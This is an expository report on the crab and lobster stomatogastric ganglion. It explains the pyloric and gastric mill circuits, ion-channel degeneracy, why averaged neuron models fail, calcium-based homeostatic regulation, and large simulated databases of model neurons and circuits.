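# Degeneracy and neuromodulation in the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion

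## The ganglion, its neurons and its two rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) is a cluster of about 30 nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles of crabs, lobsters and their relatives. One region of the stomach, the gastric mill, chews food with three internal teeth, and the next region, the pylorus, filters the food before it reaches the midgut (Gutierrez and Grashow, 2009, *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*). The ganglion produces a fast pyloric rhythm, with a cycle of about one second, and a slow gastric mill rhythm, with a cycle of roughly 6 to 10 seconds.

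Physiologists have studied this small circuit since at least the early 1970s, and much of what follows comes from Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University. The ganglion is well known outside its field for two findings. Neurons and synapses with very different electrical properties can produce the same rhythm, and chemical signals called neuromodulators can make one fixed set of connections produce several rhythms. Both findings raise the question of whether a circuit has one correct explanation. Researchers who take apart trained artificial neural networks now face the same question.

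### The ganglion and its neighbours

The STG lies above the stomach, inside an artery, so hormones in the blood reach it directly. It is one of four linked ganglia. According to *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, each of the two commissural ganglia has at least 500 neurons, the oesophageal ganglion has 15 to 20, and the STG has 25 to 30. That number varies between species and can vary between individuals of the same species. Many of the recordings come from the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, which has about 26 STG neurons.

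Projection neurons are cells in the commissural and oesophageal ganglia that send their axons through a single nerve, the stomatogastric nerve, into the STG, where they release neuromodulators.

Most STG cells are motor neurons, and each sends its axon through a particular nerve to particular stomach muscles. Experimenters use these paths to tell the cells apart. A cell whose axon runs in the pyloric dilator nerve is a pyloric dilator (PD) neuron, and every crab has PD neurons.

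An experimenter can cut the whole system out of the animal, pin it in a dish of cold saline and still record the pyloric rhythm, without muscles or sensory input. A circuit that can produce a rhythmic motor pattern without any input that carries the timing is called a central pattern generator. In *Central pattern generators and the control of rhythmic movements*, Marder and Bucher (2001) compare recordings from a dish with recordings from the stomach muscles of a freely behaving lobster, and the same three-phase pattern appears in both. They also warn that careful measurement often reveals differences in period and timing between the dish and the animal.

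The rhythm survives because it arises from the neurons' membrane properties and the connections between them. Neuromodulators also help sustain it, since the usual preparation keeps the neighbouring ganglia attached and their projection neurons continue to release neuromodulators into the STG. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* reports that removing this input slows the crab's pyloric rhythm and shifts the relative timing of its bursts.

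### Channels, synapses and the membrane equation

The voltage V across a neuron's membrane changes when ions cross it through ion channels, protein pores that mostly open and close as V changes. Each type of channel has a reversal potential E, the voltage at which its current drops to zero and changes direction. Open sodium and calcium channels push V up towards firing, and open potassium channels push it down. The current through each type of channel depends on the fraction of channels open at that moment, on the driving voltage V − E, and on the maximal conductance ḡ, which is the current per unit of driving voltage when every channel of that type is open. A cell with more channels of one type has a larger ḡ for it.

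Adding up the currents gives the membrane equation, in the form that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out for the squid axon in 1952:

C dV/dt = − Σᵢ ḡᵢ mᵢᵖ hᵢ (V − Eᵢ) − Σⱼ ḡⱼ sⱼ (V − Eⱼ) − G (V − V′)

C is the capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. The first sum runs over the cell's channel types. The gating variables m (activation) and h (inactivation) lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. Together with p, a small whole number, they determine the fraction of channels that are open. Models of STG neurons usually include a sodium current, a fast and a slow calcium current, three potassium currents, a leak, and an inward current called H that switches on when the voltage falls.

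In a cell at −50 mV, a potassium current with a maximal conductance of 50 mS/cm², 1 per cent of its channels open and a reversal potential of −80 mV is 50 × 0.01 × 30 = 15 µA/cm². A cell with half the maximal conductance and twice the open fraction would pass the same current at that instant. The two currents would soon differ, because the gating variables m and h keep changing. Cells with different conductances generally match over a whole cycle only if several of their currents differ together.

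The second sum covers chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter that opens channels in another. Here ḡ is the strength of the synapse, and s, again between 0 and 1, rises as the voltage of the sending cell rises. Release in the STG is graded, meaning that it follows the sending cell's voltage smoothly and does not depend on spikes alone. A synapse inhibits when its reversal potential lies below the voltage at which the receiving cell fires. Modellers of the pyloric circuit use about −70 mV for synapses that work by glutamate and −80 mV for those that work by acetylcholine, so both inhibit. (Readers who know glutamate as the main excitatory transmitter of the vertebrate brain have to set that aside here.)

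The last term describes electrical coupling, in which pores join two cells directly. G is the conductance of the connection and V′ is the neighbour's voltage. Current flows from the cell at the higher voltage to the one at the lower, and strong coupling keeps the two cells synchronized.

### One cycle of the pyloric rhythm

The core of the pyloric circuit has four types of cell. A single interneuron, the anterior burster (AB), is electrically coupled to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons. These three cells fire together and form the pacemaker kernel, which bursts without any rhythmic input. Each burst is a volley of spikes on top of a slow rise in voltage. The followers are a single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and a group of pyloric (PY) neurons, five in the crab and up to eight in lobsters. All the chemical synapses among these cells are inhibitory.

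1. The kernel bursts. AB releases glutamate and the PD neurons release acetylcholine, and both transmitters silence LP and PY.
2. The burst ends, and the inhibition of the followers starts to decay.
3. LP fires on rebound. Its burst inhibits PY, and it also inhibits the PD neurons, which is the only feedback that the kernel gets from the followers.
4. PY fires on rebound, later than LP, and its inhibition helps to end the LP burst.
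5. The kernel bursts again and shuts both followers down.

In rebound, a cell fires because it has just been inhibited. Inhibition lowers the cell's voltage, which activates the inward H current and lets other inward channels that had inactivated at higher voltages become ready to open again. When the inhibition ends, the voltage rises above its earlier level and the cell fires a burst. The timing of the burst depends on the strength of the inhibition and on the cell's own currents.

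Physiologists compare cycles of different lengths using phase, which is the delay from the first spike of the PD burst to an event, divided by the period. The duty cycle is the length of a burst divided by the period. In recordings from 99 lobsters (*Homarus americanus*), the period averaged 1.51 seconds and the PD burst 0.58 seconds. LP began 0.80 seconds into the cycle, a phase of about 0.53, and PY began at 1.14 seconds, a phase of about 0.76. The LP burst overlapped the start of the PY burst by about 0.06 seconds.

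The pyloric rhythm can speed up while its neurons keep firing at the same phases, or relative points in the cycle. Warming a crab's ganglion by 10°C roughly halves the pyloric period, yet the phases stay stable between 7°C and 23°C, as Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) note in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*.

LP fires before PY partly because the kernel inhibits its followers through two transmitters with different speeds. In models of the circuit, once the sending cell goes quiet, the glutamate conductance decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds and the acetylcholine conductance with one of 100 milliseconds. After 100 milliseconds, about 8 per cent of the glutamate conductance remains, compared with about 37 per cent of the acetylcholine conductance. Recordings suggest that LP receives mostly the fast glutamate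 input and PY mostly the slow acetylcholine input, so LP escapes inhibition first. In some simulated networks where LP receives mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast, PY fires first. The followers' membrane properties also contribute to the usual order, since PY neurons rebound more slowly than LP even after identical inhibition.

| Connection | Transmitter | Decay | Strength or role in the animal |
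|---|---|---|---|
| AB to LP | glutamate | fast | strong |
| PD to LP | acetylcholine | slow | weak |
| AB to PY | glutamate | fast | weak |
| PD to PY | acetylcholine | slow | strong |
| LP to PD | glutamate | fast | only feedback to the kernel |
| LP to PY | glutamate | fast | weak |
| PY to LP | glutamate | fast | relatively strong |

Modellers often keep only these seven synapses and three model neurons, one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. This reduction leaves out two other pyloric cells, the ventricular dilator (VD) and inferior cardiac (IC) neurons. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) still used it in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

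### The gastric mill rhythm

The slow rhythm has a half-centre at its core instead of a pacemaker of this kind. A half-centre is a pair of neurons that inhibit each other and so burst in turn, though neither has to be able to burst alone. Here the pair is the lateral gastric (LG) motor neuron and interneuron 1 (Int1). The rhythm also needs modulatory input to start. Two projection neurons in the commissural ganglia, MCN1 and CPN2, can start it, either when an experimenter stimulates them or when they are spontaneously active. Powell and colleagues saw a gastric mill rhythm in 4 of 10 crab preparations before any stimulation.

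MCN1 slowly excites LG, while Int1 inhibits it. In every pyloric cycle, AB briefly inhibits Int1, which releases LG from inhibition for a moment. LG's voltage climbs a little higher at each release until, after several cycles, it crosses threshold and LG bursts. The gastric mill period therefore tends to be a whole number of pyloric periods, from about 5 to 25 in the recordings of Powell and colleagues. The half-centre can still run at 11°C with the pyloric pacemaker switched off, so the pyloric rhythm times the gastric mill rhythm but is not strictly necessary for it. Some neurons take part in both rhythms. VD and IC fire in time with the pyloric rhythm, and their activity also rises and falls with the gastric mill rhythm.

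### Degeneracy, redundancy and neuromodulators

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations.

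Redundant parts are identical and do the same job. The review *Degeneracy* gives the example of a jellyfish's many pacemaker cells, each of which can generate the animal's swimming rhythm. According to the same review, the functions of degenerate parts overlap only partially, so two structures may do the same thing under some conditions and different things under others. The pyloric kernel has something close to both redundancy and degeneracy. Its two PD neurons are near-copies of each other, whereas AB and PD are different kinds of neuron that both silence LP, with inhibition that fades at different rates.

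Neuroscientists apply the word "degeneracy" to whole sets of parameters as well as to parts. Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues define it in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* as multiple sets of solutions that give very similar performance. In the STG, a solution is one complete list of maximal conductances for channels and synapses that produces the target rhythm.

A neuromodulator changes the properties of neurons and synapses for seconds to hours, whereas the fast transmitters in the pyloric cycle open channels for a fraction of a second. Neuromodulators include amines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and many peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Some ordinary transmitters, such as acetylcholine, also act as neuromodulators through a slower type of receptor. Neuromodulators alter the rhythm by changing how ion channels open and how strong synapses are.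 Marder and Bucher list three routes by which neuromodulators reach the STG: projection neurons from the other ganglia, sensory neurons from the periphery, and hormones in the blood.

### What makes it a good test case

To tell whether two animals with different conductances have the same circuit, we need to know the circuit. Physiologists established the STG's connections in lobsters by recording from pairs of cells and by deleting cells one at a time to see which connections and rhythms remained, and the core circuit is the same in crabs, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. Identifying single neurons and recording from connected pairs is much harder in vertebrates. An experimenter who measures a current in LP in fifty crabs is measuring the same type of cell each time, and so can attribute the spread to differences between animals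 or to the measurement, rather than to a mix of cell types.

The output is also easy to measure. Electrodes on the motor nerves record spikes without touching the cells, and the pyloric dilator nerve carries spikes only from PD neurons, so recording from it gives the period directly. Fifteen numbers (the period, burst lengths, gaps, delays, duty cycles and phases) describe a pyloric rhythm well enough to decide whether two animals, or an animal and a model, produce the same one. Throughout this report, "the same" means that these fifteen numbers agree to within the variation among normal animals.

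The wiring diagram shows which cells connect, through which transmitter and with what sign, but not the maximal conductances of the channels in each cell. These conductances can vary severalfold between animals, even in the same identified neuron.

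## How one neuron gets the same firing from different ion channels

PD neurons burst about once a second despite this spread in their conductances, partly because only the sum of the currents changes the voltage, so a change in one current can cancel a change in another.

### Trading one current against another

The trade is easiest to see in a cell whose channels stay open at every voltage. O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, built such a toy cell with one outward conductance, g₁ (reversal potential −90 mV), and two inward ones, g₂ (−30 mV) and g₃ (+50 mV). Its voltage settles where the three currents add up to zero:

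g₁(V + 90) + g₂(V + 30) + g₃(V − 50) = 0

If the target is −50 mV, the equation becomes 40g₁ = 20g₂ + 100g₃, or g₁ = 0.5g₂ + 2.5g₃. The sets (g₁, g₂, g₃) = (3, 1, 1), (3, 6, 0) and (6, 2, 2) all satisfy it. The cell at (3, 6, 0) has no g₃ channels and still rests at −50 mV. In a space with one axis for each conductance, all the solutions lie on a plane.

Bursting neurons are harder to match because the balance has to hold through the whole burst cycle. Drion, Franci and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Input Conductances Shape Neuronal Spiking*, proposed adding up the effects of all the channels on each timescale to get a few totals called dynamic input conductances. According to Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms*, a bursting cell needs three of these totals. The fast total governs the upstroke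 of each spike. The slow total governs the downstroke and whether the cell can switch between rest and spiking. The ultraslow total governs the period and duty cycle of the burst. Cells with similar totals at the firing threshold fire in similar ways.

A model STG neuron usually has eight maximal conductances. If three totals have to stay constant, five conductances can vary as long as the other three adjust. The slow calcium current, CaS, and the A current, a fast and short-lived potassium current, have opposite effects on the slow total, so a cell can raise both together and keep its firing pattern. If two calcium currents have the same effect, one can rise as the other falls.

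*Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* describes 1,000 model neurons that burst at about 1 Hz with a duty cycle of about 20 per cent, like the PD neurons of crabs and lobsters. The six studied more closely have nearly the same voltage trace, though their conductance densities differ by as much as threefold. Each current's share of the total over time also differs among the six. A channel with a larger maximal conductance usually contributes more current, but not always, so conductances alone are not enough to tell which channels contribute most.

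### Mapping the space of conductances

Goldman, Golowasch and colleagues (2001), in *Global Structure, Robustness, and Modulation of Neuronal Models*, varied the five maximal conductances of a model neuron and classified the resulting cells as silent, steadily firing or bursting. Changing several conductances together in certain combinations leaves the firing pattern the same, while small changes to a few conductances in other combinations switch the cell from one pattern to another. The earlier *Dependence of firing pattern on intrinsic ionic conductances* (2000) describes the insensitive combinations as directions along which a neuron's conductances may drift without much change in its firing.

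A neuron can therefore be robust to some changes in its conductances and sensitive to others. A neuromodulator that changes a sensitive combination of conductances has a strong effect, and the size of that effect can depend on the conductances the cell already has. Goldman and colleagues checked some of these predictions in living STG neurons with the dynamic clamp, a technique in which a computer injects the current that a chosen artificial channel would pass into a neuron.

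Astrid Prinz, Cyrus Billimoria and Eve Marder searched a larger space in 2003. They gave each of eight maximal conductances six evenly spaced values, starting at zero, and simulated all 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations. Sodium conductance, for example, ranged from 0 to 500 mS/cm² in steps of 100. The laboratory's description of the database, *1.7 million model neurons*, lists 1,120,235 bursting cells, about two-thirds of the total, of which 1,065,225 burst regularly. Prinz and her colleagues later extended the method to about 20 million model circuits.

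The two-thirds of models classed as bursting include those with any period, duty cycle or number of spikes, whereas a PD neuron has to meet much narrower criteria. The model also treats the neuron as a single point with no branches or axon. Hudson and Prinz (2010), who reused the database in *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, explain that seven of the model's eight conductances come from unidentified STG cells in culture and that the H current comes from neurons in the guinea pig thalamus. The database shows how many combinations of these conductances can produce bursting, but not which ones occur in crabs.

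### Why the average neuron can fail

Modellers usually measure each conductance in several animals and put the means into a model. Whether this works depends on the shape of the region containing the combinations of conductances that produce the right firing. For example, a neuron with two conductances might fire correctly whenever at least one of them is small. The combinations (1, 5) and (5, 1) would then work, but their mean, (3, 3), would fail because neither conductance is small. On a graph, the working region is L-shaped, and the mean falls between the arms.

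Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, drew 2,000 random sets of maximal conductances for a model neuron with five voltage-dependent conductances. They kept the 164 cells that fired exactly one spike at the top of each slow wave of voltage, to represent recordings of one identified neuron in 164 animals. A model built from the average conductances of these cells fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

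Two of the five conductances, fast sodium and the delayed rectifier (Kd), explain the failure. The sodium conductance drives the upstroke of a spike, and Kd, a potassium conductance, brings the voltage back down. To fire a second spike in the same burst, a cell needs enough Kd current to reset the membrane after the first spike and enough sodium current to drive the second. A cell with too little of either conductance fires only one spike, so the one-spike cells form an L shape when the two conductances are plotted against each other.

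| Model cell | Sodium (mS/cm²) | Kd (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| High sodium, low Kd | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Both low | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Low sodium, high Kd | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Mean of all 164 one-spike cells | 283 | 38 | 3 |
| A cell between the arms of the L | 229 | 60.2 | more than 1 |

The cell in the last row sits almost exactly halfway between (400, 20) and (50, 100), although its other three conductances differ from theirs.

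The method still fails when the spread is included along with the mean. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more models from inside the ellipse that marks one standard deviation around the mean, taking the covariances into account, and only 28 per cent were one-spike bursters. Separate histograms of the sodium and Kd values did not reveal the L, since neither showed two distinct groups. It appears only when both values come from the same cell, so an experimenter who measures sodium in one set of animals and Kd in another will miss it.

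The paper leaves open how often averaging fails in real neurons. In its recordings of the inferior cardiac (IC) neuron from 22 crabs, three potassium conductances varied three- to fourfold between animals, with standard deviations of about a third of the mean. The simulated one-spike cells varied far more, with a standard deviation for the Kd conductance larger than its mean. If real cells cluster in one part of the region, their average may work well. Averaging also worked in the model for cells with two or more spikes per burst. For example, the mean of the two-spike cells was itself a two-spike cell.

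### Ratios and uniform scaling

In the toy cell, multiplying every conductance by the same factor multiplies every current by that factor, so currents that summed to zero still do. The step from (3, 1, 1) to (6, 2, 2) is an example, and it leaves the ratios between conductances unchanged. A spiking neuron scaled this way matches the original only approximately, because its capacitance has not changed and the larger net current moves the voltage faster.

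Scaling does change how the cell responds to input. A current of 10 µA/cm² injected into the toy cell with conductances of 3, 1 and 1 mS/cm² moves the voltage by 10/5 = 2 mV, but only by 1 mV after the conductances are doubled. Fyon and colleagues simulated a bursting STG neuron and a mammalian dopamine neuron, and found that multiplying all the conductances by 2 or by 10 kept the firing pattern but made the cell less responsive to an inhibitory input.

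If ratios matter, neurons of one type should show correlations between their conductances. Hudson and Prinz looked for them in the database of 1.7 million cells. They grouped the cells by activity, for example regular bursters with a duty cycle between 0.1 and 0.2, and tested every pair of conductances within each group. A pair counted as correlated only if it passed strict tests for both dependence and a linear trend. In that group of bursters, CaS rises with the calcium-activated potassium conductance (KCa), with a rank correlation of 0.63. The same bursters also tend to have high Kd and low leak, but the rank correlation between those two conductances is close to zero, as it would be if the two preferences were independent.

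Each activity type had its own combination of correlated pairs, as real STG cell types do. But 32 per cent of the correlations in the database were negative, while experiments on identified neurons had by then found only positive ones. The database also differed from the animals in that 80 per cent of its correlations involved a calcium conductance. Calcium conductances are difficult to measure, so experimenters may have missed many of these correlations.

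Hudson and Prinz then did the reverse, choosing cells only because their conductances fitted a given correlation. These cells were more likely to have the feature of activity associated with that correlation. The effect was less clear when they defined a cell type by several features at once. They also cite a detailed model of the LP neuron that Adam Taylor and colleagues fitted to nine measured features, which showed no strong linear correlations. A fixed ratio of conductances helps a neuron fire correctly but is apparently not necessary.

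The work of Fyon and colleagues suggests why some pairs of conductances correlate positively, some negatively and some hardly at all. For each of their two models, they collected many sets of parameters that give the same firing. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads the most. The widest direction accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in both models and was roughly aligned with the line of uniform scaling. The angle between them was about 37 degrees in the STG model and 26 degrees in the dopamine model (cosines of 0.8 and 0.9).

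The other kind of variation changes the ratios between conductances but preserves the dynamic input conductances. Fyon and colleagues built new sets of cells to study each kind separately. When they varied only the leak and let the other conductances follow, every pair correlated positively along lines close to the origin. Some pairs correlated positively and others negatively when they fixed the leak and varied only the ratios. A real population probably mixes both kinds of variation. Scaling would make two calcium currents with similar effects rise together, while substitution would make one rise as the other falls, so the measured correlation depends on which effect is larger.

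### How a cell can reach a solution without a blueprint

Ion channels last for hours, days or weeks, but a neuron may last for years, so it has to replace its channels constantly without losing its firing pattern. In every solution described so far, the right number of each channel depends on the other channels, which makes it hard to fix each number in advance. Theorists have proposed that the cell instead regulates its average activity, and that the individual conductances settle at whatever values result.

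Calcium is the usual candidate for the signal. Calcium channels open when the voltage rises, so the average calcium concentration inside the cell follows its electrical activity. Calcium also affects proteins that switch genes on and off. In their 2013 simple model cell, O'Leary and colleagues let calcium control each conductance separately, at its own rate. When calcium was above its target, the inward conductances fell and the outward one rose, and the opposite happened below the target. From random starting points, the cells all reached the target calcium, but at different places on the plane of solutions.

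The regulation did not need careful tuning. When the modellers reversed the rule for one inward conductance, so that it moved calcium away from the target, the cells still reached the target because the other two conductances outweighed it. With rates and directions chosen at random, 62 per cent of the toy models reached the target with reasonable conductances.

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, gave the rule a biochemical form. Cells make each channel protein from messenger RNA (mRNA), a working copy of the channel's gene. For channel i, with mRNA level mᵢ and maximal conductance gᵢ, the simplified equations are:

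τᵢ dmᵢ/dt = Ca_target − [Ca]

τ_g dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

While calcium is below the target, every mRNA rises, with the time constant τᵢ setting how slowly, and each conductance follows its mRNA. In the fuller version of the model, calcium affects how fast the cell makes an enzyme, which the cell breaks down at a constant rate. The enzyme level stops changing at the one calcium concentration where production equals breakdown. The target is therefore a ratio of two rate constants, and the cell need not store it separately.

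The correlations follow in a few lines. Integrating the mRNA equation from a start near zero gives

mᵢ = (1/τᵢ) × ∫ (Ca_target − [Ca]) dt

The integral is the calcium error added up over the cell's history. It contains no i, so it is the same for every channel in that cell. Call it S. Once calcium has reached the target, the mRNAs stop changing and each conductance settles at its mRNA level, so gᵢ = S/τᵢ. For any two channels S cancels:

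gᵢ/gⱼ = τⱼ/τᵢ

The ratio of two conductances is the same in every cell, even though S varies. Plotting one conductance against another across many cells therefore gives a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the ratio of the two time constants.

The toy cell with reversal potentials of −90, −30 and +50 mV can illustrate this rule too. Add a fixed leak of conductance L that reverses at −60 mV, and let the time constants for g₁, g₂ and g₃ be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, so that the conductances are S, S/2 and S/2. At the target of −50 mV the currents balance when

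100(S/2) + 20(S/2) − 40S = 10L

which gives S = L/2. A cell with a leak of 1 therefore ends at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and a cell with a leak of 4 ends at (2, 1, 1). The conductances differ fourfold between the two cells and the ratios are identical.

O'Leary and colleagues' full 2014 model behaves in much the same way. They started 20 simulated neurons with small random conductances and with leak conductances spanning a hundredfold range. The final conductances varied severalfold, but all the neurons burst in a similar pattern. Different sets of time constants produced different cell types, including steady spikers, bursters and cells that burst on rebound. The time constants set the direction a cell moves through conductance space, and the calcium target sets how far it goes. The same kind of rule, applied to synapses as well, assembled a working pattern-generating network.

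Real STG neurons do show linear correlations between channel mRNAs, with slopes that depend on the cell type. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* mentions an unpublished observation that, without neuromodulators, the correlations between currents vanish in about two hours. This is a difficulty for a slow calcium rule, because activity-driven changes in conductances usually take many hours or days. Newer models, such as the one in *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate*, keep the calcium rule and add a separate controller for neuromodulation.

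### Regulated cells and randomly chosen cells

A correlation between conductances that comes from regulation reflects the route a cell took, but does not prove that the cell's firing requires that ratio. O'Leary and colleagues tested this in 2013 with an older, more complex model of a bursting neuron, which has seven voltage-dependent conductances and three calcium sensors. The sensors respond to the fast calcium changes of spikes, the slow waves of bursts and the overall average. Of 9,370 randomly started cells, 8,087 (86 per cent) reached the targets for all three sensors.

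For comparison, the group drew two million sets of conductances at random, with no regulation, and kept the 8,638 (about one in 230) whose activity came within 10 per cent of the same targets. Regulation reaches a solution far more reliably than random sampling does, and it reaches a particular subset of solutions. The two populations had markedly different correlations, and the randomly chosen cells showed less structure overall. A few relationships, including one between CaS and the A current, appeared in both populations, which makes them better candidates for something bursting depends on.

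Bursting also varied widely within both populations, with different waveforms, frequencies and numbers of spikes, so meeting the calcium targets narrowed the firing pattern but did not fully determine it. To limit computing time, the simulations used a regulation time constant of five seconds, which is far shorter than in real neurons.

### Where the rule breaks down

The 2014 model runs into a problem when different channels have different calcium targets. Suppose one regulator controls the inward channels and stops at one calcium level, while another controls the outward channels and stops at a slightly higher one. Calcium cannot stay at both levels, so at least one regulator keeps accumulating error and its channels increase without limit, a problem engineers call windup. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that a single master regulator is preferable, and perhaps necessary, in a model of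 this kind.

O'Leary points out in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation* that when channels have overlapping roles, one set can make up for the loss of another, which protects a neuron against mutations. In the 2014 model, cells fully compensated for some channel deletions, but in other cases the compensation itself damaged the cell's function.

The toy cell shows how both can happen. With a leak of 1 and conductances of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it rests at −50 mV. Deleting g₂ lowers the voltage to about −53 mV. Calcium drops below the target, so the regulator raises the two remaining conductances. When both have doubled, to 1 and 0.5, the voltage is back at −50 mV.

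Deleting g₃ instead lowers the voltage to about −64 mV. Calcium again drops, and the regulator again raises the remaining conductances. These are g₁, which is outward, and g₂, which is only weakly inward, in a fixed ratio of 2 to 1. Doubling them takes the voltage to −66 mV, and raising them further takes it towards −70 mV. Calcium therefore never returns to its target, and the regulator keeps raising the conductances, making the cell quieter with each increase.

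Without any g₃ channels, the cell would rest at −50 mV if it had no g₁ and a g₂ of 0.5. The regulator cannot reach this solution because it changes every conductance in proportion, and the solution needs a different ratio. Proportional change is the one adjustment this rule makes well, and it suits a growing neuron, which needs more of every channel in roughly the same proportions. But the same limit still applies, and as the title of *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* indicates, removing a channel type can undo the compensation for growth.

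## How one rhythm comes from many model circuits

A circuit has more ways to compensate than a single neuron does, because changes in synapses can make up for changes in channels. For example, a larger H current in LP can make up for weaker inhibition from the kernel, since the H current and inhibition both help LP rebound. To test how far such compensation can go, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit in 2004 and counted the ones that produced a normal rhythm.

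### Building 20 million circuits

The reduced circuit had three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have a maximal conductance of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), and the three synapses onto PY could also have 1 nS. A synapse at 0 nS is missing, while one at 100 nS holds the receiving cell near the synapse's reversal potential for as long as the transmitter acts. With five possible strengths for four of the synapses and six for the other three, there are 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths.

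The neurons came from the database of 1.7 million model cells. The combined AB/PD cell had to burst every 1 to 2 seconds without input, with a duty cycle between 0.3 and 0.4. Nine cells met these and a few other criteria, and the modellers kept five that differed widely. The LP and PY cells had to fire a rebound burst after both weak and strong inhibition. Cells that fired within 250 milliseconds of the end of the weak inhibition became LP candidates, and cells that took 300 to 500 milliseconds became PY candidates. The modellers chose five of the 31 LP candidates and six of the 57 PY candidates. This gave 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of neurons, and pairing each with 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths gave 20,250,000 circuits.

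Every neuron selected for the search behaved as its role required before it joined a circuit, and every PY cell was already slower to rebound than every LP cell. The search therefore shows how many ways suitable neurons can combine, not how often neurons with random channels would make a working circuit. It also covers a wider range of synapses than of cells. All five LP models have the same sodium conductance and no fast calcium current, and two of the six PY models differ only in their H current and leak.

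### Which circuits produce a pyloric rhythm

Most of the circuits did not produce the normal three-phase pattern. In some, a cell stayed silent or fired without pausing. In others, PY burst only once every two cycles, or fired before LP. Five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced five different kinds of output, only one of which was normal. The same was true of five circuits with identical neurons but different synapses.

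Prinz and her colleagues called a circuit "pyloric-like" if all three cells burst periodically and in the right order. In every cycle, the AB/PD burst had to end before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. Of the circuits tested, 4,047,375, or 20 per cent, met these criteria. Together they included every tested strength of every synapse and all 150 combinations of neurons.

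A rhythm can have the right order and still be far too slow, or have bursts of the wrong length. The modellers therefore turned to the recordings from 99 lobsters and the fifteen features that describe their rhythms. They called a circuit "pyloric" only if each of its fifteen features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' mean. Seven of the fifteen show how wide these limits are:

| Feature | Lobster mean | Accepted range |
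|---|---|---|
| Period (s) | 1.51 | 0.95 to 2.07 |
| PD burst length (s) | 0.58 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| LP burst length (s) | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.63 |
| PY burst length (s) | 0.53 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Gap from LP end to PY start (s) | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Phase of LP start | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Phase of PY start | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.88 |

A total of 452,516 circuits passed, or 11 per cent of the pyloric-like circuits and 2.2 per cent of the whole database. Each of the 150 combinations of neurons could still produce a pyloric rhythm with some set of synapses.

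The fifteen criteria are less strict than their number implies, because the features overlap. The period and five event times (the end of the PD burst, and the start and end of the LP and PY bursts) determine all fifteen. None of the criteria covers the shape of the voltage or the number of spikes in a burst. The 2.2 per cent depends on the values the modellers chose for the grid. Adding a synapse strength of 300 nS, for example, would change the percentage without changing any of the circuits already found. The number and variety of working circuits are therefore more informative than their share of the total.

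### Different circuits with nearly the same rhythm

Because the accepted ranges are wide, two pyloric circuits can still have noticeably different rhythms. Prinz and her colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric circuit, and for each one collected all the pyloric circuits that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on all fifteen features. They found 534 circuits like the fast one, 633 like the medium one and 207 like the slow one.

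The circuits in each group had very similar rhythms but very different synapses and model neurons. Some synapses varied somewhat less in strength than in the full pyloric set, but most still ranged from negligible to very strong. Every LP model and every PY model appeared in all three groups.

The modellers also compared two pyloric circuits in detail. The voltage traces of their three cells look almost the same, with similar burst lengths and timing, but every channel and synapse conductance in the comparison differs at least threefold between the two circuits. Averaging the conductances of such circuits is no more reliable than averaging those of single neurons.

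### What the working circuits had in common

One synapse, from LP to PY, could not vary freely. It was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of the pyloric circuits, and never stronger than 30 nS. Recordings show that it is weak in the animal too. A strong connection probably disrupts the timing of the bursts. In lobsters PY usually starts just before LP stops, and strong inhibition from LP would tend to delay PY until the LP burst was over. A strong connection does not by itself prevent the right order of bursts, since the pyloric-like circuits included every strength of this synapse.

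The rhythm's period depended mostly on the choice of pacemaker. The fast, medium and slow groups contained different subsets of the five AB/PD models. The table gives five of each model's eight conductances, in mS/cm², and its period when it bursts alone.

| AB/PD model | Sodium | Slow calcium (CaS) | A current | KCa | Kd | Period alone (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 6 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 1.46 |
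| 2 | 100 | 6 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 200 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 40 | 5 | 125 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 300 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 125 | 1.64 |

Models 1 and 2 differ fourfold in sodium conductance and twofold in KCa, but their periods differ by only 0.03 seconds. The period therefore does not determine the pacemaker's channel conductances.

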